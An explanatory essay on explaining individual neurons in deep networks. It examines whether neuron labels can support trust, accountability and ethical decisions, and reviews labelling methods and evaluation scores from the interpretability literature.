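# Explaining individual neurons as a basis for trust, accountability and ethical decisions in deep networks

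## What interpretability was meant to provide

Interpretability research tries to make trained machine learning models understandable to people. Some researchers study single neurons. They search a network for neurons that respond to nouns, say, or to the names of months, write a short description of each, and switch neurons off to see what changes. A common justification for this work is that people rely on AI systems for diagnoses, loans and bail decisions, and need grounds for trusting those systems or refusing to. Several papers that make this argument cite the same source, a critical essay that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton wrote in 2016.

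### Networks and neurons

A deep neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. It starts from numbers that encode an image, a sentence or a patient's record. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, and the last layer produces the output, such as a label, a risk score or the next word of a text. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules of the calculation by hand. Deep networks are called black boxes because anyone with access to a trained network can read every weight, but the weights alone give no useful explanation of how it gets from an X-ray to "pneumonia".

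The neuron, or unit, is the basic computing element. In its simplest form it computes

a = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers that reach the neuron, and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The product w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b, called the bias, shifts the total up or down, and the max replaces any negative total with zero. If a neuron has weights 2 and −0.5 and a bias of −0.2, the inputs 1 and 3 give a total of 2 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which the neuron outputs. If the second input rises to 5, the total falls to −0.7 and the neuron outputs zero. The output a is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that a neuron "fires" on inputs that give it a high activation.

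Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. Neurons of the kind just described sit in the transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and each one adds its activation times a vector, a list of numbers fixed by training. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output vector vᵢ, it contributes aᵢvᵢ, and the contributions of all the neurons in the layer add up. Many recent models replace the max with a smoother function or multiply two weighted sums together, so activations can also be negative, but the contribution keeps this form. One can therefore describe such a neuron both by what makes it fire and by what it adds when it does.

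Some papers use the word much more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of research on language models, counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron. By that definition, one layer block of BERT-base, an early transformer, has 768 neurons at its output, and one attention head, a component that moves information between words, has 64. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani and other colleagues, 2020) also uses the term for a dimension of a whole transformer block's output. Such a dimension has no weights w or output vector v of its own. It is one coordinate of the running state, to which many MLP neurons and attention heads have added. Two papers that report findings about "neurons" may therefore be about quite different objects.

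### Where accuracy falls short

The usual test of a model is its accuracy on examples held back from training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that if people want an interpretation as well as a good score, the score must leave out something they care about. On his account, demand for interpretability arises when the quantity a model optimises diverges from the harms and benefits of using it in the world. A firm that automates hiring, for example, wants productive employees and also wants to act ethically and legally. It can roughly measure productivity, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a function for an algorithm to maximise. The divergence can also arise when customers' tastes shift, new products arrive, or the model's own decisions alter the environment it learned from.

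Lipton read papers that called for interpretability or claimed to achieve it, and collected the motives they gave. He found these motives diverse and sometimes conflicting. In a 2016 workshop paper, he grouped them under trust, causality, transferability and informativeness. He added fair and ethical decision-making as a fifth heading when he revised the paper, and kept it in the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

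The first aim is trust, which Lipton says could mean several things. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability is unnecessary. Trust might also be a feeling, since a person may be more at ease with a model they understand, whether or not the understanding serves any purpose. Or it might be confidence that the model will serve the real objectives under real conditions, where these differ from the ones in training. A police department may trust a model to forecast crime rates but not to account for racial bias in the crime data, or for the effect of sending more officers to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The magazine version of the paper adds a fourth meaning, willingness to give up control, which depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If it fails only where people fail too,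 handing over the decision isn't expected to make results worse, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, someone should keep supervising it.

Explaining how a model works inside helps with some of these demands more than others. It is unnecessary for the first. It may make people feel at ease with the model without making the model more reliable. People deciding whether to give up control could learn much of what they need by comparing the model's errors with human errors, which doesn't require looking inside it. An explanation has the most to offer when people want confidence about conditions that no test set covers.

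Lipton's remaining motives are causality, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Under causality, Lipton notes that researchers hope to use the associations a model has learned, such as the one between thalidomide and birth defects, to form causal hypotheses they can test by experiment. Informativeness concerns models that advise people instead of acting. A diagnostic system that points a doctor to similar past cases may help the doctor even if it does not explain how it works. The third motive is the worry that accuracy gives little assurance that a model's decisions are fair or ethical. For example, courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release, and accuracy does not show that those predictions are free of racial discrimination.

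Transferability is the hope that a model will still work in situations unlike those in its training data. Lipton's example is a pneumonia risk model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The original account of that model is more precise about what an interpretation did and did not contribute.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of patient features. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly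 chosen survivor.) The researchers nonetheless judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

The reason came from a third method, which learned readable if-then rules and was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk. A test on held-back patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

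The rule-based system had learned the asthma rule, so the researchers inferred that the neural networks surely had too, although nobody had read the rule in a network. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or deleting the asthma feature. But they held back from using the networks because there might be other rules of the same kind that they had no means of finding. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned to send them home.

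Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, and fitted a kind of model that is both accurate and readable:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the expected outcome, transformed to a scale on which contributions add up. The right side is the sum of a constant, one function for each feature, and one function for each of a few chosen pairs of features. A doctor can view each function as a graph or a heat map. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression. The asthma pattern was visible, and an expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared, suspiciously, to protect patients. In the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications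 Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that the network of the 1990s had probably also learned patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system happened not to learn rules about them.

The case is strong evidence that accuracy can hide a dangerous pattern, but it supports explaining neurons less directly. The researchers found the fault by training a second, readable model on the same data, and they dealt with it by declining to use the black box. An analyst of neurons would have had to find the asthma effect among the network's unlabeled hidden units, and would then have faced the project's original worry about what else the network had learned.

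### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides methods that claim to make models interpretable into two families. Transparency concerns how a model works, while post-hoc explanation gives people more information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

"The Mythos of Model Interpretability" distinguishes three levels of transparency. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person be able to take the inputs and parameters and carry out every step of the calculation in reasonable time. Most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, but few would claim to hold a thousand in mind at once. By this standard, a large decision tree is as opaque as a neural network. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "patients with diastolic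 blood pressure over 150". The additive pneumonia model comes close to this ideal. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

Even a part of a model that looks intuitive can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The meaning of a single weight or neuron depends on the rest of the model.

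Lipton's paper describes several forms of post-hoc explanation: text that a second model generates to justify the first model's choices, a picture of what a network has learned, a map of the pixels that most affect a particular output, and a set of similar examples. He remarks that humans are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since we give reasons for our decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. Post-hoc explanation appeals to engineers because it lets them explain an opaque model without giving up any of its accuracy.

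Explaining a neuron involves both sides of this division. Researchers seek decomposability, since they assign a meaning to a part of the model, but they usually work post hoc, looking at which inputs make the neuron fire after training. Lipton discusses one such technique, in which Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google altered an image step by step to raise the activation of chosen hidden nodes. For some nodes, dog faces appeared all over the picture. Lipton classes the technique as post-hoc visualisation and grants that the images can give clues to what the network has learned.

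The classification matters because it determines what must be proved. Lipton writes that if a model satisfies some form of transparency, its makers can show this directly. Those who offer a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and give evidence that it meets that objective. A neuron label such as "fires on dog faces" is a hypothesis that someone formed from a sample of images, though it sounds like a fact about the mechanism. A tree node labelled "blood pressure over 150", by contrast, applies that rule by construction. The neuron label therefore needs evidence both that it is true and that it serves the researcher's stated purpose. Even with good labels for a few hundred neurons, a network is still far from decomposable in Lipton's sense, which covers every part.

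### How neuron research took up the paper

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), from a group at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT, seems to be the first of the neuron papers to rely on Lipton in this way. It opens by observing that people consider interpretation important for increasing trust in AI, informing decision makers and assisting ethical decisions, and it cites Lipton for all three. It describes its goal as "post-hoc decomposibility", again in his sense, although his scheme puts the two terms in opposite categories.

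In the paper's experiments, Dalvi and colleagues recorded the activations of neurons in translation and language models, trained a simple classifier to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech from them, and ranked the neurons by their classifier weights. They then set high-ranking and low-ranking neurons to zero and compared the effects on tagging accuracy, translation quality and how well the language model predicted text. The experiments involved no decision makers and did not measure trust. That is not a flaw in a study of how networks encode language, but it means the rest of the paper does not support its opening sentence.

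Accountability appears in a broader survey that two members of the group published in the same month, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. Belinkov and Glass (2018) write there that arguments for interpretability usually mention accountability, trust, fairness, safety and reliability, and they credit the list to both Lipton and a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models*, a conference tutorial outline by Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), repeats the sentence from Dalvi and colleagues almost word for word, with trust, information and ethics but still without accountability. The neuron survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, from the same year and revised in 2022, combines the two lists. It calls the black-box nature of networks a major obstacle wherever fairness, trust, accountability, reliability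 and ethical decision-making matter as much as performance, and it cites only Lipton. Four of these five terms match the list in Belinkov and Glass, which suggests that the list was carried over and the reference to Doshi-Velez and Kim was dropped.

The citations of Lipton are partly right. He does discuss trust, information for decision makers and, in the revised version, ethics. Accountability is not among his headings, and his closest remark is that little of the published work addresses contestability, an affected person's ability to dispute a decision. The larger difference is that the introductions to neuron papers treat these motives as settled reasons for doing the research. Lipton reports them as things other people have said, asks what they mean, and finds that interpretability would be pointless under one common reading of trust. Madsen and colleagues are more careful in *Post-hoc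 Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models. They credit Lipton with trust and transferability, and treat accountability as a separate motive, because people need an explanation to hold a person or company responsible when a model goes wrong.

Sajjad and colleagues also give practical reasons for studying single neurons. Engineers could control bias, or other aspects of a system's behaviour, once they know which neurons to adjust. They could shrink a model by removing neurons that contribute little, select the most useful neurons as features for another task, or use the important neurons to guide the design of new networks. Dalvi and colleagues had already proposed looking for neurons responsible for gender, race or politeness; their example of politeness is a translation system that has to choose between the German "Sie" and "du". These aims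 are more modest than trust and much easier to check. If someone deletes a tenth of the neurons and the model translates as well as before, the method has worked, regardless of what the neurons mean. Controlling bias also requires knowing whether the model uses the information found in its neurons. Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that, around 2022, most studies did not establish this, and there were no standard benchmarks for comparing the results of different methods.

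Recent papers still justify interpretability as a basis for trust. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside networks, gives safety and trust as the field's primary goal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) is more careful, saying that rigorous tests of explanations should allow people to place "appropriate trust" in models, which may turn out to be little trust. The ethical motive, which for Lipton concerned decisions about people, such as bail, now also covers models' own ethical reasoning. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) audits this reasoning in a language model, using neuron descriptions from the research organisation Transluce. Its material includes 54 prompts and 31 answers to trolley problems, the thought experiments about whom to save from a runaway tram.

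### From a neuron to a trusted decision

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its neurons is labeled "lung opacity", a cloudy area that is a real sign of the disease, but the neuron actually responds to markings that the hospital puts on its images. A clinician who reads the label will trust the model more than it deserves. For the explanation of a neuron to justify trust, each of the following would have to hold.

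1. *The neuron has a label.* Someone, or some program, must find a description that people understand and that fits this neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no short description.
2. *The label is true.* The neuron must fire on cloudy lungs and stay quiet on hospital markings, including on images from hospitals that the labeller never saw.
3. *The neuron affects the decision.* Information can be present in a network and go unused. Belinkov and Glass cite a study of machine translation in which a classifier could read the right tense from the network's internal state about 90% of the time, while the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time.
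4. *Someone can correct what is wrong.* If the neuron tracks hospital markings, engineers need a way to remove its influence that does not damage the rest of the model, and a way to check that the same information does not reach the output through other neurons.
5. *The explanation improves the clinician's trust.* Trust is warranted when it rests on how reliable the model is for the purpose in question, and rises and falls with it. An explanation that makes clinicians more confident in good and bad predictions alike has failed, even if every word of it is true.
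6. *Someone answers for the outcome.* Accountability requires a person or an institution that owes the patient an answer and can face consequences, and the patient needs a way to dispute the decision. A correct account of a neuron can serve as evidence in such a dispute, but it cannot create the duty to answer.

Not every use needs all six. An engineer who only wants a smaller model can do without neuron labels, and a hospital may have good grounds for trusting a model that has long made accurate predictions on patients like its own, even if nobody has explained any of its neurons. But a paper that offers neuron labels as a reason for clinicians to trust a model needs the first three and the fifth, with separate evidence for each.

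## How a neuron is given an explanation and how the explanation is tested

Most neuron descriptions state which inputs make a neuron fire. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats such a description as a human-readable approximation of the function that turns an input into an activation. A good description must therefore be right about both the inputs that make the neuron fire and those that don't. Many labelling methods use only inputs that make the neuron fire strongly, which causes much of the error in labels.

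### Reading the strongest examples

In the simplest method, a researcher runs a collection of texts or images, called a probing dataset, through a trained network and looks at the items that activate the neuron most. The researcher then labels the neuron with whatever those items have in common. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues describes a study in which Kádár and others extracted the 20 five-word sequences that activated each neuron most and named the patterns by hand. Na and others later automated the naming. They split the top sentences into words and phrases, built artificial sentences around each one, and checked which set activated the neuron most. The artificial sentences are often ungrammatical, so the neuron may be reacting to something odd about them, such as repetition.

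The top of the list leaves out some information, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 sentences through a model, and 500 of them are about sport. A neuron fires on 200 sentences, 150 of which are about sport.

| | About sport | Not about sport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Neuron silent | 350 | 9,450 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

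Three numbers describe how well the label "sport" fits. Precision is the share of sentences that make the neuron fire that are about sport, 150/200 = 0.75. Recall is the share of sport sentences that make the neuron fire, 150/500 = 0.30. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap. It is the number of sentences that are about sport and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions, 150/(200 + 500 − 150) = 150/550 = 0.27. A random set of 500 sentences would share about ten with the neuron and have an IoU of about 0.01, so chance does not explain the neuron's link with sport.

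Suppose the neuron responds to reports of who won, strongly for matches and more weakly for elections. The 20 strongest sentences could then all be match reports, and "sport" would look like a complete description. The 50 election sentences are further down the list, and the 350 sentences about stadiums, injuries and transfer fees are not on it because the neuron does not fire on them. Someone who read all 200 firing sentences would discover the elections but still could not estimate recall, because firing examples do not show how much writing about sport the neuron fails to fire on.

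Precision and recall can be confusing in this literature because their meanings depend on what is treated as the prediction. The sport example treats the neuron as a detector of sport. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing, which swaps the two terms, so 0.75 would be the recall and 0.30 the precision.

### The same neuron on different text

A neuron's label also depends on which collection of text is searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's final layer, drawing on four collections with a total of 624,712 sentences. "Neuron" here means a coordinate of the layer's output, which is one of the broader uses of the word. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meanings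 of songs. In Wikipedia passages gathered for a question-answering task, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, people pulled documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and been confident in the resulting label.

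To compare such readings with chance, two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random draws. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. They also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. A pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron stands for something, since most random mixtures of neurons produce one too. Across the four collections, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

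Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mostly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible activations. The extreme end of almost any direction therefore falls in a cluster of related sentences, and the cluster differs between collections. The study annotated few neurons, all in one model. It also found some meaning that carried over between collections. For about 13% of word and neuron pairs in the novels and 11% in the question-answering passages, the word appeared steadily more often as the neuron's activation rose. Some 3% of pairs showed this pattern in both, roughly twice the share expected if the two collections were unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

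### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

If the data already carry labels, a program can count the silences too. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as "dog" or "grass". For every neuron, the program keeps the image regions with activations above a high threshold, computes their IoU with the marked regions for each concept, and assigns the concept with the highest score. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, write the same score for text as

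IoU(n, C) = |{w : z(n, w) > δ} ∩ C| / |{w : z(n, w) > δ} ∪ C|

where z(n, w) is the activation of neuron n on word w, δ is the threshold, and C is the set of words that belong to the concept.

Compositional explanations, which Mu and Andreas proposed in 2020, extend the search to logical combinations of concepts, such as "water OR river". For the neuron in the sport example, "match results OR election results" would fit far better than either part. A longer formula is more likely to fit by chance, so researchers should check it on data they didn't use in the search. Another variant, CLIP-Dissect, replaces the human annotations with a model trained on images and captions, so researchers can use a list of 20,000 English words instead of about a thousand hand-labeled concepts.

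All of these methods choose the best match from a list of concepts. If the right concept isn't on the list, they still return a label, and it looks like any other label.

Probing classifiers, which Dalvi and colleagues used to rank neurons in 2018, work in the opposite direction, from a concept to neurons. The classifier learns from words that people have already tagged to predict a tag c, such as past tense, from the activations z(w) of all the neurons on word w. Training minimises

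L(θ) = −Σ log P(c | z(w)) + λ₁ Σ|θᵢ| + λ₂ Σθᵢ²

The first term is the prediction error, and θᵢ is the weight on neuron i. The other two terms are regularisation penalties on large weights, with strengths set by λ₁ and λ₂. When two neurons carry almost the same signal, the λ₁ penalty (L1, or lasso) tends to keep one and push the other's weight to zero, so it favours a few specialised neurons. The λ₂ penalty (L2, or ridge) spreads the weight over both. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties together, a combination called ElasticNet. A neuron's ranking therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of penalty.

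A probe also learns from its own training, so high accuracy does not prove that the chosen neurons are the right ones. Fan and colleagues showed this for parts of speech in BERT. Their classifier reached an accuracy of 0.95 with the 30 neurons ranked highest by the ridge method, 0.81 with 30 random neurons, and 0.92 with 100 random neurons. They attribute the high accuracy with random neurons to the classifier's capacity to learn the task by itself. It could also mean that information about parts of speech is spread over most of the layer, and we cannot tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right. Researchers partly control for memorisation by giving words arbitrary tags and checking how well a probe learns them.

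Because there was no correct ranking to check against, Fan and colleagues compared six ranking methods with one another. They report that the best of them share more than 60% of their top neurons. Average overlap across all six was much lower, and even the method that agreed most with the others had a mean IoU of 0.27 with them, compared with 0.02 for a random ranking. Agreement is some evidence that the methods are right, but methods that make similar assumptions can make the same mistakes. A high rank also does not describe everything a neuron responds to, since the best single indicator of past tense may also fire on many other things.

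### Building an input that makes the neuron fire

Researchers can also construct an input instead of searching for one, as in the pictures where Mordvintsev and colleagues found dog faces. These pictures, called feature visualisations, usually start from random noise, and a person still has to describe the result. The method can reveal a pattern that no image in the dataset contains. It is harder to apply to text because a word cannot change by a small amount, but Poerner and others addressed this in 2018 by using a smooth blend of possible words instead of a single word.

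A visualisation that makes a neuron fire may be processed differently from the natural images that also make it fire. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using neurons in the last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1, where each neuron stands for a known class. They fed the visualisation for a class such as "cat" into the network and measured how closely the activations in each earlier layer matched those for real photographs of cats. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

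Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can learn from such pictures. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation on image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation method would give the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two values f_max and f_min. Without looking at the pictures, someone could predict f(x) for a new image by always guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, and would never be wrong by more than half the range between f_min and f_max. For neural networks in general, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any such method and any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same pictures and values for which some prediction is off by at least half the range.

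For example, suppose a network's only input is the brightness x of a grey pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two of its neurons have activations x and x¹⁰. Both activations are lowest for a black pixel and highest for a white one, so the neurons' visualisations are identical. But at a brightness of 0.8, the first neuron's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11.

The pictures do not guarantee that one can correctly predict even whether a new image will bring the neuron closer to its maximum or its minimum. This remains true if one also knows that the network was trained in the standard way, or that the activation only ever rises with the inputs. Among the classes of function that Geirhos and colleagues examined, full guarantees exist only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

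These worst-case results don't show that a typical neuron will mislead a careful observer, and researchers who combine visualisations with real examples have more information than the theorem assumes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore and form hypotheses, but never to confirm them. They also found that someone with control over a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary images. Finding out how well people can use such visualisations requires experiments with people.

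### Descriptions written by language models

Human readers cannot label hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and to test the explanations. For each neuron, GPT-4 received text excerpts on which the neuron had fired strongly, with the neuron's activation on every token (a word or word fragment), and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the predictions for five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0, and the real values are 0, 1, 7, 9 and 0, the correlation is 0.98. Predictions unrelated to the real activations would score about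 zero.

This procedure, called simulation scoring, improves on reading examples because it tests the description's predictions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons, of which over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also did worse than human labellers, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a successful example, a neuron that GPT-4 described as firing on citations. In the excerpt it reproduces, the neuron fires on a reference to chapter and verse, which the survey takes as confirming the description.

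A much stricter test of the same descriptions showed that a few matching excerpts are weak confirmation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron fired on text that fit its description, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 fitting words or phrases and put them into sentences. They inspected these sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether that text fit the description.

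On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test items that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the items they fired on fit the descriptions. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the sport example. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. A neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores; the correlation was −0.1.

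Huang and colleagues explain that a bad description could score well because the simulation score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if an excerpt contains "2001", and the five high-activation excerpts will not. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

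The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, since OpenAI claimed only that the high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be weak activations that the descriptions were never meant to cover. This doesn't explain why the neuron didn't fire on "Thursday", though, and a person who reads "days of the week" will not guess that the description applies only to the strongest activations.

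Part of the problem is that the explanations are ambiguous. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and "pizza and related food items" may or may not cover pasta or flour. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead. That would make clear what an explanation predicts, but most of the people whose trust it is supposed to inform could not read it.

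### Larger catalogues and agents that experiment

By late 2024, describing neurons had become much cheaper. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released Transluce's descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, at a cost of about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total. They drew their examples from a million chat conversations as well as web text, since a chat model may have neurons that rarely fire on ordinary prose. They described positive and negative activations separately. One neuron, for example, has strongly positive activations on mentions of eastern places, such as the eastern Sierra, and strongly negative ones on mentions of the Pacific Northwest.

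The main improvement was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best. For each neuron, a language model trained for the purpose wrote 25 candidates from varying sets of 10 to 20 examples, and a second model scored them by simulation. In a demonstration with five candidates, the examples for one neuron included capitalised legal text, Russian, Italian and a software bug report. The best candidate, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86, while one about technical information scored 0.01. Choi and colleagues found that, for a subset of neurons, the automatic descriptions scored slightly higher than ones people had written, 0.61 to 0.55.

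That comparison uses 20 of the strongest excerpts and five random ones for each neuron. It has the same weakness that Huang and colleagues identified, because five random excerpts will seldom include a near miss. Choi and colleagues also report that a model's behaviour sometimes depends on neurons at more ordinary levels of activation, which their descriptions may not cover. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to explain a particular decision, because the neuron may matter to that decision at an activation level that no one examined when labelling it.

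For image models, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* presents Describe-and-Dissect, which uses existing multimodal models to write free-form descriptions of neurons, without labelled data or a fixed list of concepts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe MAIA, an agent built on a language model that runs experiments on a neuron by proposing inputs, reading the activations and using the results to design the next test. Such an agent could test the sport neuron with one sentence about a stadium's finances and another about an election, and immediately find that "sport" is wrong. These experiments supply the near misses that random text lacks, but only those the agent proposes.

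### Reading what the neuron writes

A description of the inputs that activate a neuron leaves out what the neuron does with them. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both.

In a transformer, a researcher can work out part of a neuron's explanation from the weights, without a probing dataset. The model multiplies the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Neuron i adds its activation aᵢ times its output weight vector vᵢ to the stream, so it adds approximately aᵢUvᵢ to the scores if later layers don't change its contribution. When its activation is positive, the neuron makes the tokens with the largest entries in Uvᵢ more likely and those with the most negative entries less likely.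 Alternatively, a researcher can hold the neuron at a high activation while the model processes some text and record which tokens become more probable. This method includes the effects of later layers, but its results depend on the text.

The text that activates a neuron can differ a good deal from the tokens the neuron promotes. A neuron may fire on phrases about bidding and promote words about warfare, and neither fact alone would suggest that it relates to competition and conflict. The list of promoted tokens is least informative in early layers, where it may look like nonsense because neurons there act mostly by feeding later neurons. The list also does not show how much a particular decision depends on the neuron, which researchers test by ablation.

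### Scores that miss a wrong label

Testing whether a label is true requires a score, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that many common scores cannot detect obvious errors. The paper tests 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies, by deliberately corrupting correct labels. The Missing Labels test removes the label at random from half of the inputs that carry it. The Extra Labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many carry it. A usable score should fall in both tests. The paper runs both tests on neurons in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons every time.

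The percentages below are for real neurons.

| Score | What it measures | Fell with labels missing | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of firing examples | Share of firing inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Rating of labelled examples | Share of labelled inputs on which the neuron fires | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of all inputs on which label and neuron agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
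| Correlation, top and random inputs | How closely label and activation rise and fall together | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | The same, without favouring strong activations | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | Overlap of firing and labelled inputs | 93.6% | 99.8% |

The zero in the first row is for what may be the most common check, in which people look at a neuron's top examples and judge whether the label fits. Their ratings never fell when the label became too broad, however wrong it was about inputs that don't activate the neuron. For example, if a neuron fires on cats and dogs, "animal" fits every top example as well as "pet" does.

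Accuracy has a different weakness, which the sport example also shows. The label "sport" and the neuron disagree on 50 + 350 = 400 sentences, so the label is 96% accurate. A label that predicts the neuron never fires would be wrong on only 200 sentences, making it 98% accurate. When a neuron rarely fires, accuracy depends mostly on the thousands of inputs where the neuron doesn't fire and the label doesn't apply. The researchers found that this imbalance explains most of the failures. On simulated neurons that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, nearly every score passed the Extra Labels test, but many neurons fire far less often.

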